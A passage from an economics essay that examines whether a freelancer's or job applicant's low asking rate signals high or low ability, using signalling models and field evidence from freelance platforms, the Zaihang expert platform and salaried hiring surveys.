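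If only able workers ask for $40, every applicant the client tests at that rate will pass. Because tests cost money, the client will be tempted to stop testing. If it stops, weak workers can ask for $40 as well. The arrangement is most stable when the client would meet the applicant anyway, for instance to discuss the work, and can judge ability at little extra cost.

The check need not be accurate. Judd and Riordan (1994), in *Price and Quality in a New Product Monopoly*, found that a high price can indicate quality even if good products cost no more to make than bad ones. Baye and Harbaugh explain that buyers in this model combine the price with their own rough impressions. Better products also earn higher expected profits in the model, so sellers have a reason to provide quality. A client who has looked through a developer's portfolio but is unsure how to judge it is in much the same position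 as these buyers.

Buyers can also learn about a product by using it. Milgrom and Roberts (1984; final version 1986) model a firm that chooses a new product's introductory price and how much to spend on advertising that contains no direct information. Repeat purchases are crucial to the model, because buyers who like the product come back.

When customers buy repeatedly, either a low or a high first price can signal good quality. In *The Theory of Industrial Organization* (1988), Tirole explains that two effects work in opposite directions when buyers differ in how much they value quality. A firm with a good product can charge satisfied customers more later, so it has a reason to attract many of them early with a low price. But if each unit of the good product costs more to make, the firm may prefer to serve fewer customers at a high price. A high first price signals quality only if the difference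 in costs outweighs the value of future sales. The book includes an exercise with a numerical example of each result.

### Able newcomers who work cheaply for a first review

The clearest case for reading a low rate as a sign of high ability comes from a simpler model in the same book. In that model, a low-quality seller can sell only once, because nobody comes back, while a high-quality seller will also sell in the next period at a good price. Only the high-quality seller can therefore afford to lose money on the first sale.

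Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, adapted the model to freelancers. Workers know their own ability and are active for two periods, starting without reviews. Each client posts a job with a budget w, the most it will pay, and workers bid w or less. When a worker finishes a job, the client leaves a public review that reveals the worker's ability. In the second period, clients hire able workers at w, and less able workers find no work on the platform. The outside options are cH for able workers and cL for less able ones. Workers weight second-period earnings by β.

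Suppose an able newcomer wins a first job at a rate of a. Compared with staying off the platform, the newcomer gains

(a − cH) + β(w − cH).

A less able newcomer who bids the same gains only a − cL, because there is no second job. To make a bid that less able workers won't copy, the able newcomer has to go down to a = cL. That is below the able newcomer's own outside option, so the first job brings a loss of cH − cL. The loss is worth taking if

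β(w − cH) ≥ cH − cL.

Suppose the budget is $30 and the outside options are $14 and $10. The able newcomer asks for $10, loses $4 on the first job and earns $16 more than the outside option on the second. If β is 0.5, that $16 is worth $8 in advance, so the condition holds and the newcomer comes out $4 ahead. If β is 0.2, it is worth $3.20, so the condition fails and the newcomer would do better to stay away. The newcomer breaks even at β = 0.25.

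When the condition holds, a client who sees a newcomer ask for $10 can be confident that the newcomer is able, because a weak worker who took the job for $10 would gain nothing from it and would get a bad review. But a small discount does not show that a newcomer is able in this model. A newcomer who takes 20% off the budget and asks for $24 may well be weak, since a weak worker would gladly do one job for $24.

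β covers more than patience. It also has to reflect how likely a good review is to bring another job. Ahmed and colleagues' model has just one later job, but if a review led to five more, each with a weight of 0.2, they would be worth 5 × $3.20 = $16 in advance, well above the $4 loss. If newcomers expect to leave the platform soon, or doubt that anyone reads reviews, β is low and they have no reason to work cheaply.

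Tirole derives the same condition for products, with production costs in place of outside options. A low price can reveal high quality only if the value of repeat business, which he calls the Nelson effect, is larger than the low-quality seller's cost advantage, which he calls the Schmalensee effect.

An able worker's better outside option makes a low rate harder to use as a signal, because it increases the loss side of this condition. In the earlier example, rates went up to $40 and the outside options were $24 for able workers and $10 for the others. An able newcomer would lose $14 on the first job and gain $16 on the second, so β would have to be at least 0.875. If both outside options were $10, a high rate could not separate the groups without testing, but a low rate could for any β above zero. A high rate is therefore more likely to be the good sign when outside options differ widely,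 and a low rate when they differ little.

Public reviews matter because many clients can learn from them about one good job. In Ahmed and colleagues' model, clients stay for only one period, so all later work comes from other people who read the review. They defend this assumption by noting that newcomers' contracts in their data last 6.4 hours on average, which gives a client little reason to train anyone. *Learning quality through prices and word-of-mouth communication* (2018) makes a related point about products. A low price brings in more buyers, who spread more news about the product, so a seller who knows that the news will be good has more reason to charge a low price.

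The model depends heavily on the assumption that one bad review ends a weak worker's career. Tirole warns that the results change dramatically if low-quality sellers can still make a profit once buyers know what they are selling. If all buyers are alike, and a good seller would make money over the two periods even if mistaken for a bad one, buyers cannot infer quality from the price. If buyers differ, either a high or a low price can signal quality. Many freelancers of modest ability find steady work at modest rates, so a client should not assume that only an excellent newcomer would start at a low rate.

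### Workers who have to be worth trusting

These models treat ability as fixed, but the quality of work also depends on effort. Tirole describes a model in which sellers choose their quality each period and buyers react to the quality they got last time. A seller will keep quality high only if they would lose something by lowering it, so the price must include a quality premium, a margin above cost. The premium must be at least r(c1 − c0), where c1 is the cost of high quality, c0 the cost of low quality and r the interest rate per period.

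Suppose a job costs a developer $14 in time and effort if done carefully and $10 if done carelessly, and that r is 0.5, which is high because future work is uncertain. The premium must be at least $2, so the developer must be paid $16 a job. At $15, the developer makes a profit of $1 on each careful job, and an endless series of them is worth $3 today. A single careless job makes a profit of $5. A client who hires this developer for $15 should therefore expect careless work, however able the developer is. The premium must also be larger if clients take longer to discover poor work, since the developer can then profit from it for longer.

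The idea is old. Tirole quotes a passage in which Adam Smith attributes the high wages of goldsmiths and jewellers to the precious metals that customers entrust to them.

A low rate can therefore mean different things at different stages of a career. Tirole notes that if new firms can enter the market freely, competition forces them to give up their future premiums in advance, for instance by selling below cost when they start. A newcomer may ask for very little for this reason, but an established developer who does so already has reviews, and may have too little at stake to take care over the work. The €300 developer in the opening case has five years' experience and good ratings, so the reputation model gives little reason to treat the low rate as a good sign.

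### Workers who are unsure of their own ability

Workers can reveal their ability through the rate they ask for only if they know how able they are. Ahmed and colleagues also consider newcomers who think they are able with probability μ. In the example with a $30 budget and β at 0.5, a newcomer who asks for $10 gives up an expected outside option of 10 + 4μ and expects 8μ from later work. The expected gain is therefore (10 + 8μ) − (10 + 4μ), or 4μ. It is $4 for someone certain of being able, $2 for someone who puts the chance at half, and nothing for someone certain of being weak.

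The low rate then separates confident workers from those who doubt themselves. A weak developer who is sure of being excellent will ask for $10, and an excellent one who expects to fail may not. If confidence is only loosely related to ability, clients learn little from the bid and must judge newcomers some other way. A high rate has the same weakness when workers choose it because they expect to pass a test.

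### How distrust of low rates can keep itself going

A market can have more than one stable outcome. In the earlier example with outside options of $10 and $24, suppose half of the workers are more able. If everybody asks for $30, the average worker is worth $35 and the client gains its usual $5, so it can accept them all. This is a pooling equilibrium as long as clients think that anyone who asks for a different rate is less able. Both groups prefer it to separation, because the less able get $30 instead of $20 and the more able get $30 instead of an average of $29.33.

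In the freelance model, workers can pool at the posted budget. Suppose an able worker's work is worth $40 to the client and a weak worker's only $5, with the budget at $30 as before. If clients believe that newcomers who bid low are weak, they expect to lose $5 by hiring a newcomer who asks for $10, so no client does. All newcomers therefore ask for $30.

That leaves them competing with experienced workers at the same rate. An experienced worker with good reviews brings the client $10. To find out whether a newcomer is any good, the client has to hold an interview, which might cost it $3. Write λ for the probability, after the interview, that the newcomer is able. Hiring the newcomer pays only if

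40λ + 5(1 − λ) − 30 − 3 ≥ 0,

which means λ must be at least 0.8. Even a newcomer who is certain to be able brings only $7 after the cost of the interview, so the client will interview newcomers only if no experienced worker is available. Fewer newcomers find work than when able ones can prove themselves by bidding low, and clients take longer to discover who is good.

The belief that low bidders are less able may be false, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that employers who never see a bid below the budget cannot learn what low bidders are like. An able newcomer could show them only by bidding low and being hired. But a client who values a low bidder's work at $5 would rather pay $30 for an experienced worker and gain $10. To match that gain, the newcomer would have to pay the client $5 for the job.

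A client's distrust of low rates can correct itself through experience if it is mild, but can last indefinitely if it is strong. Suppose a client thinks that each dollar off the rate means 50 cents less in value. By the dollar-for-dollar rule, it will still find low bidders attractive, so it will hire some of them and correct its view if they turn out better than expected. A client that thinks each dollar off means $2 less in value will never hire a low bidder, so it can't correct its view this way.

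Workers can be wrong about how clients will respond to low bids. If newcomers expect clients to reject low bids, they won't make any and will never find out that clients would have welcomed them. Ahmed and colleagues' field experiments suggest that this happened on the platform they studied.

### Which beliefs are reasonable

In an equilibrium, clients must draw correct conclusions about ability from the rates that workers actually ask for, but they can draw any conclusion from a rate that nobody asks for. This is why so many outcomes are possible. Game theorists have tried to narrow them down with refinements, which are rules about what it is reasonable to believe when someone makes an unexpected choice.

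The best known is the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987. Suppose an unexpected choice would leave a weak worker worse off even if the client responded as favourably as possible, but might leave an able worker better off. Under this criterion, the client should conclude that the worker who made the choice is able.

Suppose all newcomers in the freelance example ask for $30 and none finds work, then one asks for $9. A weak newcomer could earn $10 elsewhere and would get no second job, so they could only lose money by bidding $9. With β at 0.5, an able newcomer would lose $5 on the first job, gain $8 from the second and come out $3 ahead. The client should therefore conclude that the newcomer is able and accept. This gives able newcomers a reason to bid $9, so the pooling equilibrium does not hold. Tirole mentions the intuitive criterion as a way to select a single equilibrium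 in the original model.

The criterion does not always rule out pooling. With β at 0.2, the able newcomer would also lose by bidding $9, so the client has no reason to read that bid as a sign of ability, and pooling survives. Pooling can also survive if newcomers have a reasonable chance of winning jobs at the full budget. An able newcomer who wins a first job at $30 gains $16 now and the prospect of a second job, valued in advance at $8. Suppose that interviews let more than one in six able newcomers win jobs at $30 and screen out all the weak ones. The able then do better to keep asking for $30, because that chance is worth more than $4, the most they can gain from a bid below $10.

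In the other example, where everybody asks for $30 and the outside options are $10 and $24, the intuitive criterion does not identify which type of worker would ask for $39, because both types would gain if the client accepted. A stricter rule, based on a refinement known as divinity, compares the lowest chance of acceptance at which each type would make the request. A more able worker gains on average if the client accepts more than 40% of the time, because a refusal still leaves $24. A less able worker, left with $10 after a refusal, needs about 69%. Since the more able worker would take the risk at lower chances of acceptance, the client should attribute the request to that type and accept it. The stricter rule therefore eliminates pooling at $30.

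Ellingsen slightly changed demand in his model and used standard refinements to single out the best separating outcome, which in this example has h at 1/3. Bagwell and Overgaard likewise find that the intuitive criterion rules out all pooling in their model and all but the cheapest form of separation. Passing such a test does not make an outcome desirable, since both groups of workers in this example would have been better off if everyone had kept asking for $30.

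The same rule can justify distrusting a low rate. Suppose the two groups have separated, with h at 1/3, and a worker asks for $30. A less able worker gains from this if the client accepts more than half the time, but a more able worker, who already expects $29.33, gains only if the client accepts more than 89% of the time. The client should conclude that the worker is less able and refuse, although it would have accepted the same rate if everyone had asked for it. So a client is right to distrust a cut from $40 to $30 in this market, though it would be wrong to distrust a newcomer's $9 bid in the freelance market when β is 0.5.

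These rules describe what a client would conclude after working out what each type of worker could gain. Real clients may not think this way, so they can keep a mistaken belief even where one of the rules excludes it.

An employer can use the features below to judge whether able workers in a particular market would ask for more or for less. Most markets have several of these features at once. Tirole warns that a mixture of informed buyers and repeat purchases is likely to make it harder to infer a seller's ability from the price, since an able seller can charge informed buyers a high price and becomes reluctant to start low.

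| Market feature | Asking rate it makes a good sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good work leads to repeat work | Low, for newcomers | Able newcomers earn back the discount on later jobs. |
| Clients leave accurate public reviews | Low, for newcomers | One good job impresses many later clients, and a weak worker cannot hide a bad one. |
| Able workers have much better outside options | High | A refusal costs them less, and a very low first rate costs them more. If outside options are similar, a low first rate is the more likely signal. |
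| Clients check ability before hiring | High | Weak workers who ask for a lot seldom get it. |
| Workers know their own ability well | Either, depending on the other features | If workers don't know it, their rates show confidence more than ability. |

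## Checking the inference against freelance hiring

Data entry on a freelance platform suits the reputation model. The jobs are short, clients leave public reviews, and many newcomers have little other work, so an able newcomer has good reason to bid low at first. Yet few newcomers do, and many believe clients would distrust them if they did. Ahmed and colleagues tested how clients respond to low bids, then examined why newcomers are reluctant to make them.

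### Changing only the bid

On the platform studied, a client posts a job with a budget, and workers pay about $1.35 to apply. The client sees a list showing each applicant's work history, bid and the opening of their cover letter, and can click on an applicant to read more. Applicants cannot see each other's bids.

The researchers set up four profiles of data-entry workers in Pakistan. Two had never completed a job. For the other two, the researchers built up work histories in early 2025 with the same number of jobs and the same ratings. From May to August, all four profiles applied for data-entry and virtual-assistant jobs with fixed budgets, each time with a new cover letter. In each pair, one profile, chosen at random, asked for the full posted budget and the other asked for 80% of it. The final data cover 2,812 applications to 703 jobs, with a median budget of about $50.

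A lower bid saves the client money and may also change the client's opinion of the worker. An experiment with only newcomers would have shown whether clients favour low bids overall, but not how much each effect contributed. The established workers help to separate the effects because clients can judge these workers by their reviews. Their bids should add little to what clients think of their ability, so a discount is mostly a saving. If clients take a low bid from a newcomer as a bad sign, that offsets some of the appeal of the saving, and newcomers should gain less from a discount than established workers do.

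The researchers counted a view when a client opened an application, and a callback when the client wrote to the applicant with a question or an offer.

| | Full budget | 80% of budget | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers, views | 4.55% | 9.39% | +4.84 |
| Established workers, views | 9.53% | 10.53% | +1.00 |
| Newcomers, callbacks | 3.41% | 5.26% | +1.85 |
| Established workers, callbacks | 5.26% | 6.12% | +0.86 |

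Newcomers gained more from the discount than established workers did, which is the opposite of what a low-rate penalty would produce. Newcomers at 80% of the budget got exactly as many callbacks as established workers at the full budget, so for these jobs a 20% discount made up for having no work history.

### What the discount does to a worker's pay

A worker who asks for 20% less needs 25% more jobs to earn the same. Callbacks rose by 54% for newcomers and by 16% for established workers, so the discount seems to raise earnings for newcomers and lower them for established workers. The table shows what a worker would earn from 100 applications if every job had a budget of $100 and every callback led to a job at the asking rate.

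| | Jobs | Pay per job | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, full budget | 3.41 | $100 | $341 |
| Newcomer, 80% of budget | 5.26 | $80 | $421 |
| Established worker, full budget | 5.26 | $100 | $526 |
| Established worker, 80% of budget | 6.12 | $80 | $490 |

Fees for 100 applications come to about $135 whatever the worker bids, so they matter more when jobs are small. If the budgets were $40, a newcomer who always bid the full budget would earn about $136, which only just covers the fees. A newcomer who bid 80% of the budget would have about $33 left after fees.

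On $100 jobs, the discount brings newcomers about $80 more, but they have to do 1.85 more jobs to earn it, which works out to about $43 per additional job. Someone who could earn more than $43 elsewhere in the time one job takes would be worse off discounting, unless the additional reviews led to better work later.

Ahmed and colleagues tried to include that later work, using the platform's records of how earnings grow as workers complete more jobs. They calculated that a newcomer who always takes 20% off would earn $596 in the first year, compared with $297 for one who never does. Part of that gap arises because the calculation assumes a $50 budget for the low bidder's first job and $40 for the other's, since the jobs on which low bids got a reply had larger budgets.

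Nobody knows how many callbacks would have become jobs. Wu explains in *Lower Prices, Lower Chances* that the researchers turned down every callback so that the profiles would keep the same number of completed jobs. A client might write to a cheap newcomer out of curiosity and then hire someone else.

### Whether clients drew a conclusion about ability

The callback percentages represent small numbers of messages. Newcomers received 24 callbacks at the full budget and 37 at the lower rate, a gain of 13, while established workers received 37 and 43, a gain of 6. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size between the two gains (p = 0.363). The newcomers' gain is less likely to be chance (p = 0.024). However, the true increase in their callback rate could plausibly be as small as 0.2 percentage points, and they need an increase of about 0.85 points to earn as much as they would without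 the discount.

The difference between the two groups is clearer for views (p = 0.013). But opening an application takes a client almost no effort, and a client who is suspicious of a newcomer's low rate might open the application to check. A callback takes more effort and is better evidence that the client wanted the worker.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that employers "do not interpret low wage bids as quality signals". They also suggest that clients see a newcomer's low bid as a willingness to invest in a reputation, which would make it a good sign. They did not ask clients what they believed, so the experiment can't confirm either explanation.

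Clients could have thought less of the low bidders and still called them back more often. On a $50 job, the discount saves the client $10. If the client takes the low bid to mean that the work will be worth $4 less, the client is still $6 better off, so by the dollar-for-dollar rule the low bid is more attractive than the full one. Newcomers would lose callbacks only if clients marked down the value of their work by more than $10. The experiment is good evidence that most clients on this platform did not mark it down that much, but much weaker evidence that they did not mark it down at all.

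A $4 markdown should in principle also show up in the comparison with established workers. If callbacks rise in proportion to what the client gains, newcomers should get 60% of the increase that established workers get, or about 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.9, a difference of about a third of a point. The experiment found that newcomers' increase was 1 point larger, but with so few callbacks the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.1 to +3.1. That range includes the predicted shortfall, so the result is compatible with clients being mildly suspicious of low bids.

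The comparison also assumes that clients care equally about price when considering either group. Clients willing to try someone with no history may be the most interested in saving money, and their interest in a discount could hide some doubt about the worker. Established workers may also be an imperfect benchmark, because a client might wonder why someone with good reviews needs to discount, or whether that person will take much care at the lower rate. If so, clients penalised both groups to some extent, and the comparison would miss the part of the penalty that both groups share.

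Less experienced clients responded more strongly to a lower rate. Those who had posted fewer jobs than the median opened about 4% of newcomers' applications at the full budget and 12% at the lower rate. Among clients who had posted more, the figures were about 5.5% and 7%. Ahmed and colleagues argue that inexperienced clients find it harder to judge applicants and so use a low bid as a sign of quality. It seems just as likely that they are drawn to low prices and haven't yet learned what else to look for.

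The discount in this experiment raised newcomers' view rate by about four percentage points among both higher-rated and lower-rated clients, which gives newcomers less reason to worry that low bids attract bad clients. The effect was no weaker on jobs with above-median budgets, although most of those jobs were still small.

### Barring low bids

Horton's minimum wage experiment provides evidence from actual hiring. The platform stopped workers from bidding below a minimum hourly wage on randomly chosen jobs, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Minimum Wage in an Online Job Market* (2018). The experiment covered about 160,000 job postings, with minimums of $0, $2, $3 or $4 an hour, according to Marginal Revolution's *RCTs and the minimum wage* (2021).

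Removing the low bids led employers to hire less often, choose more productive workers, pay higher wages and buy far fewer hours of work. Horton attributes part of the fall in hours to the more productive workers, who finished projects in less time. If employers had already been avoiding low bidders, removing the low bids would have made little difference. When the platform later imposed a minimum on the whole market, Horton found many of the same effects.

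So many employers had been hiring at rates below the minimum, and some of them chose to hire nobody once those rates were gone. This suggests that any penalty for a low asking rate was too small to cancel the saving.

A minimum wage also removes information from bids. If the platform allows no bid below $3, a worker who would have bid $1.50 and one who would have bid $2.50 may both bid $3. Employers still picked more productive workers, so they must have used information other than the bid.

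### Why newcomers seldom ask for less

The average data-entry job in Ahmed and colleagues' records drew 64 applications, about a fifth of them from workers with at least three completed jobs. Applicants with fewer than three completed jobs had good reason to compete on price, but only 17% of them bid below the budget, and most of the rest asked for exactly the budget.

To find out why, the researchers hired 481 newcomers from 37 low- and middle-income countries to do the same data-entry task, and surveyed them afterwards. In the survey, 44% agreed that a client may take a new freelancer's lower price as a sign of low-quality work, while 29% disagreed. Fewer than 4% thought clients would take it as a sign of high quality.

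The researchers scored each person's accuracy, speed and ability to follow instructions, and privately told a random half how they compared with the other newcomers. A few days later they told everyone about another job they had posted from a different client account. In that message, they assured a separately chosen random half that this client would not judge new freelancers' quality by their prices. Some people received both the feedback and the assurance, and some received neither. More than three-quarters of each group applied, and the table shows the share of applicants who bid below the budget.

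| What the newcomer received | All applicants | Weaker performers | Better performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.5% | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| Feedback only | 14.4% | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Assurance only | 20.5% | 22.6% | 18.5% |
| Both | 19.0% | 12.8% | 25.0% |

One sentence of reassurance nearly quadrupled the share of newcomers who bid low. Many of them must have been willing to work for less all along, and had asked for the full budget because they feared how a lower bid would look. The sentence also drew their attention to price, and some may have taken it as a hint that this client wanted cheaper bids. The researchers kept the wording neutral to avoid this. In a later survey, 56% of those who had received the assurance agreed that the client would not judge them by their bids, compared with 43% of the others, so the message did change some people's minds about this.

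The last two columns show what a client could have learned from a low bid. Among newcomers who received neither message, better and weaker performers were about equally likely to bid low, so a low bid was no guide to ability. That comparison depends on only about five low bidders, but the reassured group had many more and showed much the same pattern. Feedback did not change how often weaker performers bid low, but it made better performers four times as likely as weaker ones to do so. In a pool with equal numbers of each, about four out of five low bidders would then be better performers.

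Before the feedback, newcomers knew very little about their own ability. Fewer than 3% correctly named which quarter of the group they were in on all three measures, compared with the 1.6% expected from random guessing. Afterwards, about 40% of those who had received feedback did. The better performers who responded to the feedback were mostly people who already thought that bidding low works for able newcomers but had not been sure that they were able.

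Newcomers on the platform don't normally get this kind of feedback before their first job, so a low bid from one of them gives a client little reason to think better or worse of the applicant. For this kind of work, the sensible response is to treat the discount as a saving and judge the applicant on other evidence.

### The cost of finding out alone

A newcomer could learn how clients respond to discounts by trying both full and discounted bids, so Ahmed and colleagues simulated how long that would take. The simulated newcomer starts out thinking it equally likely that a 20% discount raises the callback rate from 3.41% to 5.26%, which is the true effect, or lowers it to 2.73%. The newcomer alternates between the two kinds of bid and updates this belief perfectly after each result.

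A callback on a low bid is almost twice as likely if discounts help as if they hurt, so one such callback moves the odds from even to nearly 2 to 1. But the newcomer gets one only about every 38 applications, and each low bid that goes unanswered shifts the odds slightly back. The median newcomer needs 201 applications to become 80% sure of the truth. At the usual ten applications a month, that takes 20 months and costs $271 in fees, about a quarter of average annual income in a low-income country. A newcomer who initially thinks a discount halves the callback rate would need only 89 applications, because each callback on a low bid would be more surprising.

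Learning costs less than the full $271, because the newcomer would have to pay fees to look for work anyway. At the true callback rates, 201 applications would also yield about nine callbacks, so by then the worker might well have some reviews and no longer be a newcomer. But the simulation is too optimistic in assuming that newcomers send half of their applications at a rate they suspect will hurt them. Someone who thinks low bids put clients off is unlikely to do that a hundred times.

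### What a first job is worth

The reputation model depends on how much later work a good review brings. *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2013) measured this on oDesk, an online marketplace. Pallais invited data-entry workers to apply for ten-hour jobs, and 3,767 applied asking for $3 an hour or less. Pallais hired 952 of them at random and publicly rated their work.

In the next two months, 30% of the newcomers who received a rating with a standard comment found other work on the site, compared with 12% of the newcomers Pallais had not hired. Counting those who earned nothing, the first group earned an average of $27 and the second $10. Workers who already had a history on the site gained nothing from one more ordinary review.

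The timing suggests that the workers found more jobs because of their ratings. For just over a week, other employers could see that Pallais had hired them but could not yet see the ratings. During the week of the job, they found no more work elsewhere than the applicants Pallais had not hired. In the week after the ratings appeared, they found significantly more. This timing also makes it unlikely that they found more work simply because they had learned useful skills in ten hours of typing.

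Going by these figures, an able newcomer can probably afford a large discount on the first job. Pallais paid about $17 per worker, and a newcomer who was hired earned about $17 more over the next two months than one who was not. The average benefit across all the workers Pallais hired more than tripled by the sixth month. Not all of this is profit, because the later earnings also take work, but a 20% discount on a $17 job costs the worker less than $4.

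Reviews also seem to harm weak workers, as the model requires. Workers with a rating of one or two earned $23 less over two months than those Pallais had not hired, and workers with a five earned $34 more. Those groups may have differed in other ways, but Pallais also chose at random which workers would receive a detailed comment. Among workers with good ratings overall, a comment revealing that they had missed a deadline lowered later earnings by about $35, and one revealing that they had met it raised them by about $24.

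Although a first job is worth so much, bidding low often failed to win one. All of the newcomers in this experiment had asked for $3 an hour or less, but only 12% of those Pallais didn't hire found work in the next two months. Pallais points out that besides paying the wage, an employer has to explain the job, check the result and perhaps wait for work that never comes. About 18% of the workers Pallais hired returned no file and logged no hours, and 30% of those who did return the data got more than a third of the entries wrong. No discount on a $17 job can make up for an hour of a manager's time. Newcomers would sometimes have to pay the employer to take them on, which oDesk did not allow. Pallais also mentions Weiss's explanation, that employers may refuse lower rates for fear of attracting weaker workers, but the experiment does not distinguish this from the first explanation.

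An employer can therefore turn down a cheap newcomer without concluding anything from the low rate. The newcomer may be too risky to hire even at the lowest rate the platform allows.

### More skilled work

A low-rate penalty is more plausible in skilled work than in data entry, because a bad web developer can do far more damage than a bad typist. But Ahmed and colleagues point out that new designers and developers can show clients a portfolio. A portfolio is better evidence of ability than the bid, so clients may give less weight to a low rate even though ability matters more in this work.

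*Price Signaling and Reputation Building* (Huang, Li and Zuo, 2023) studies prices on Zaihang, a Chinese platform where people book paid consultations with experts on subjects such as careers, psychology and education, and leave reviews afterwards. In the paper's theory, as Huang explains, a good expert starts with a low price to collect good reviews and raises it later, while a poor expert starts with a high price to limit bad reviews and lowers it later.

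As this account predicts, the data show that experts with high ability that clients could not observe set lower introductory prices and raised them over time. To check that ability was the cause, Huang and colleagues used each expert's performance on another platform as an independent indication of ability. This check works only if performance on the other platform affects the Zaihang price through ability alone. But an expert who is doing well there might also charge less on Zaihang because a few cheap consultations would publicize the rest of the business.

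These results look different from those for data entry, where better performers were no more likely to bid low unless somebody told them how good they were. Experts probably know their own ability better, because they have worked in their fields before and some have a record on another platform. Huang reports that the Zaihang data are inconsistent with models in which sellers do not know their own quality. If the difference is real, clients have more reason to welcome a low first price from an experienced professional who is new to a platform than from someone who is new to the work.

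The Zaihang study shows how experts set prices, but clients may not have understood what they could infer from those prices. Its findings about introductory prices also don't apply to people who still charge low rates after building up their reviews, like the €300 developer in the opening case.

The established data-entry workers in Ahmed and colleagues' first experiment are the closest match to that developer. A 20% discount brought them 43 callbacks instead of 37, an increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.201). There was no sign that clients held the lower rate against them, but the jobs were worth about $50, whereas the developer's contract would be worth €37,500 even at the lower rate. A discount of 60% or 80% might also have raised doubts that a 20% discount did not, since 20% is within the most common range of discounts on that platform.

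## Checking the inference against salaried hiring

A client who hires a freelancer for a small job may never deal with them again, whereas a company hopes to keep an employee for years, alongside colleagues who may find out what the employee earns. Managers therefore have reasons to turn down an applicant who asks for low pay. These reasons hardly arise in the freelance experiments, and some have nothing to do with low ability.

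### What managers say about applicants who offer to work for less

During the recession of the early 1990s, many people in the north-eastern United States were looking for work, yet employers seldom cut wages. For *A Depressed Labor Market as Explained by Participants*, Bewley (1995) held 334 interviews, mostly in Connecticut, to find out why. Bewley spoke to people in companies in 258 of the interviews, and to recruiters, union leaders, counsellors of unemployed people and others in the rest. Bewley found many of them through personal contacts and let them do most of the talking, so the interviews are better evidence of how managers think than of how common their views are.

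Many unemployed people found it very hard to get work paying much less than they used to earn, which was "perhaps the clearest regularity". Most employers with good permanent jobs avoided applicants who had previously earned 20–30% more than the job paid. They called these applicants overqualified and feared they would be discontented, be a threat to their supervisors and, above all, leave as soon as they found something better.

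These employers worried that the applicant was too good for the job. Suppose a job pays $50,000 a year, and hiring and training someone costs $12,000. One applicant used to earn $50,000 and will probably stay for four years. Another used to earn $65,000, offers to do the job for $47,000 and will probably leave after one year. Hiring and training adds $3,000 a year for the first applicant and $12,000 for the second, so the first costs $53,000 a year in total and the second costs $59,000. The employer should choose the second applicant only if their work is worth at least $6,000 a year more.

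This worry should matter less in jobs that people soon leave anyway. Bewley found that employers had little objection to overqualified applicants for jobs with rapid turnover, and almost none for temporary work. Fast-growing firms welcomed such applicants because the firms could soon promote them. A six-month contract is much like temporary work, so the fear of early quitting gives the company in the opening case little reason to reject the €300 developer.

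Employers also told Bewley that new workers would resent being on a lower pay scale than workers hired earlier, and that this resentment could spread. The most precise figures on morale are about pay cuts for existing staff. Campbell and Kamlani (1997) surveyed 184 compensation executives, mostly at large American companies. According to Howitt's *Looking Inside the Labor Market* (2002), these executives thought on average that a 10% pay cut would reduce effort by about 20%. Asked for the main reason pay cuts do harm, 69% chose the loss of gratitude and loyalty.

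If the executives were right, a pay cut would cost more than it saved. But an applicant who proposes a low salary has not had their pay cut, and may feel no resentment until they learn that colleagues earn more for the same work. Employers may also exaggerate the danger of cutting pay. Davis and Krolikowski, in *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin*, found that workers who had lost their jobs were open to pay cuts that might have saved those jobs, while employers were widely unwilling to raise the subject.

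Agell and Lundborg came closer to the question of asking rates when they interviewed personnel managers and senior wage negotiators at Swedish manufacturing firms in 1991. They report in *Theories of Pay and Unemployment* (1995) that underbidding, an offer to work for less than the going wage, was "not that uncommon", but that firms seemed "quite unwilling" to hire underbidders. They also found indications of adverse selection, so fear of low ability probably played some part. Howitt notes, however, that most of the firms put fairness and morale first when they set wages. He also describes a smaller American survey by Blinder and Choi, in which managers at all 19 firms said that an unfair wage policy would reduce the quality of job applicants. Like the managers' fear in Weiss's story of the physics laboratory, their answer concerns pay for everyone, not one applicant who asks for less.

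*Survey evidence on wage rigidity and unemployment* (1999) describes a repeat of the Swedish survey in 1998, when unemployment was much higher. Only two of 153 firms had cut any wages during the 1990s, according to Eurofound's *Report finds wage rigidity remains high even during high unemployment*. One reason it lists is the absence of underbidding, where applicants offer to work for less. Perhaps applicants did not make such offers because they expected firms to refuse, as many newcomers to freelance platforms do.

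Managers may not know their own motives, and may be more comfortable telling an interviewer that an applicant would be unhappy than that the applicant would be incompetent. A laboratory market avoids this problem because the experimenter can remove differences in ability. Fehr and Falk (1999), in *Wage Rigidity in a Competitive Incomplete Contract Market*, set up markets with more workers than jobs and let workers undercut each other. When the rules fixed how much effort a worker would supply, employers took the cheap offers and wages fell. When workers chose their own effort after agreeing a wage, employers mostly declined the cheap offers and paid more, because better-paid workers tended to put in more effort. Participants picked "effort" as a number at a known cost, so no worker was more able than another. Employers can therefore have a sound reason to refuse an underbid even when it carries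 no information about ability.

An employer who fears low effort could hire the applicant and pay the usual wage anyway. That should remove the resentment, and it gives the worker less reason to leave, but it would do nothing about low ability. So if an employer likes an applicant but turns them down for asking too little, without considering paying them more, low effort is probably not the real concern.

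### Asking salaries and employers' interest

Hired.com is a recruitment site used mainly by software engineers and other technology workers in the United States. Candidates must state the salary they want, and companies see this figure next to the résumé. An interested company sends an interview request with a bid, which is the salary at which it would be willing to hire the candidate. On freelance platforms, by contrast, the worker makes the bid. Roussille (2024), in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, analysed about 114,000 Hired.com candidates and 464,000 bids.

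Candidates accepted 49% of interview requests with a bid below their asking salary, so the asking salary is not a reservation wage. Companies still took it seriously, and 77% of bids matched it exactly. Neither the asking salary nor the bid was binding, but 78% of final salary offers were within $10,000 of the bid.

Roussille measured the log difference between each candidate's asking salary and the salary predicted from their résumé. The number of bids rose as this difference increased from −0.7 (asking for half as much as similar candidates) to 0.15 (asking for about 16% more), then fell. A candidate who asks for 25% less, like the €300 developer, is at about −0.29, well inside the range in which people who asked for more also got more bids.

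If companies cared only about price, we would expect the opposite. By the dollar-for-dollar rule, a company that preferred one of two similar candidates because that candidate asked for a higher salary must have expected more than a dollar of extra value for each extra dollar of pay.

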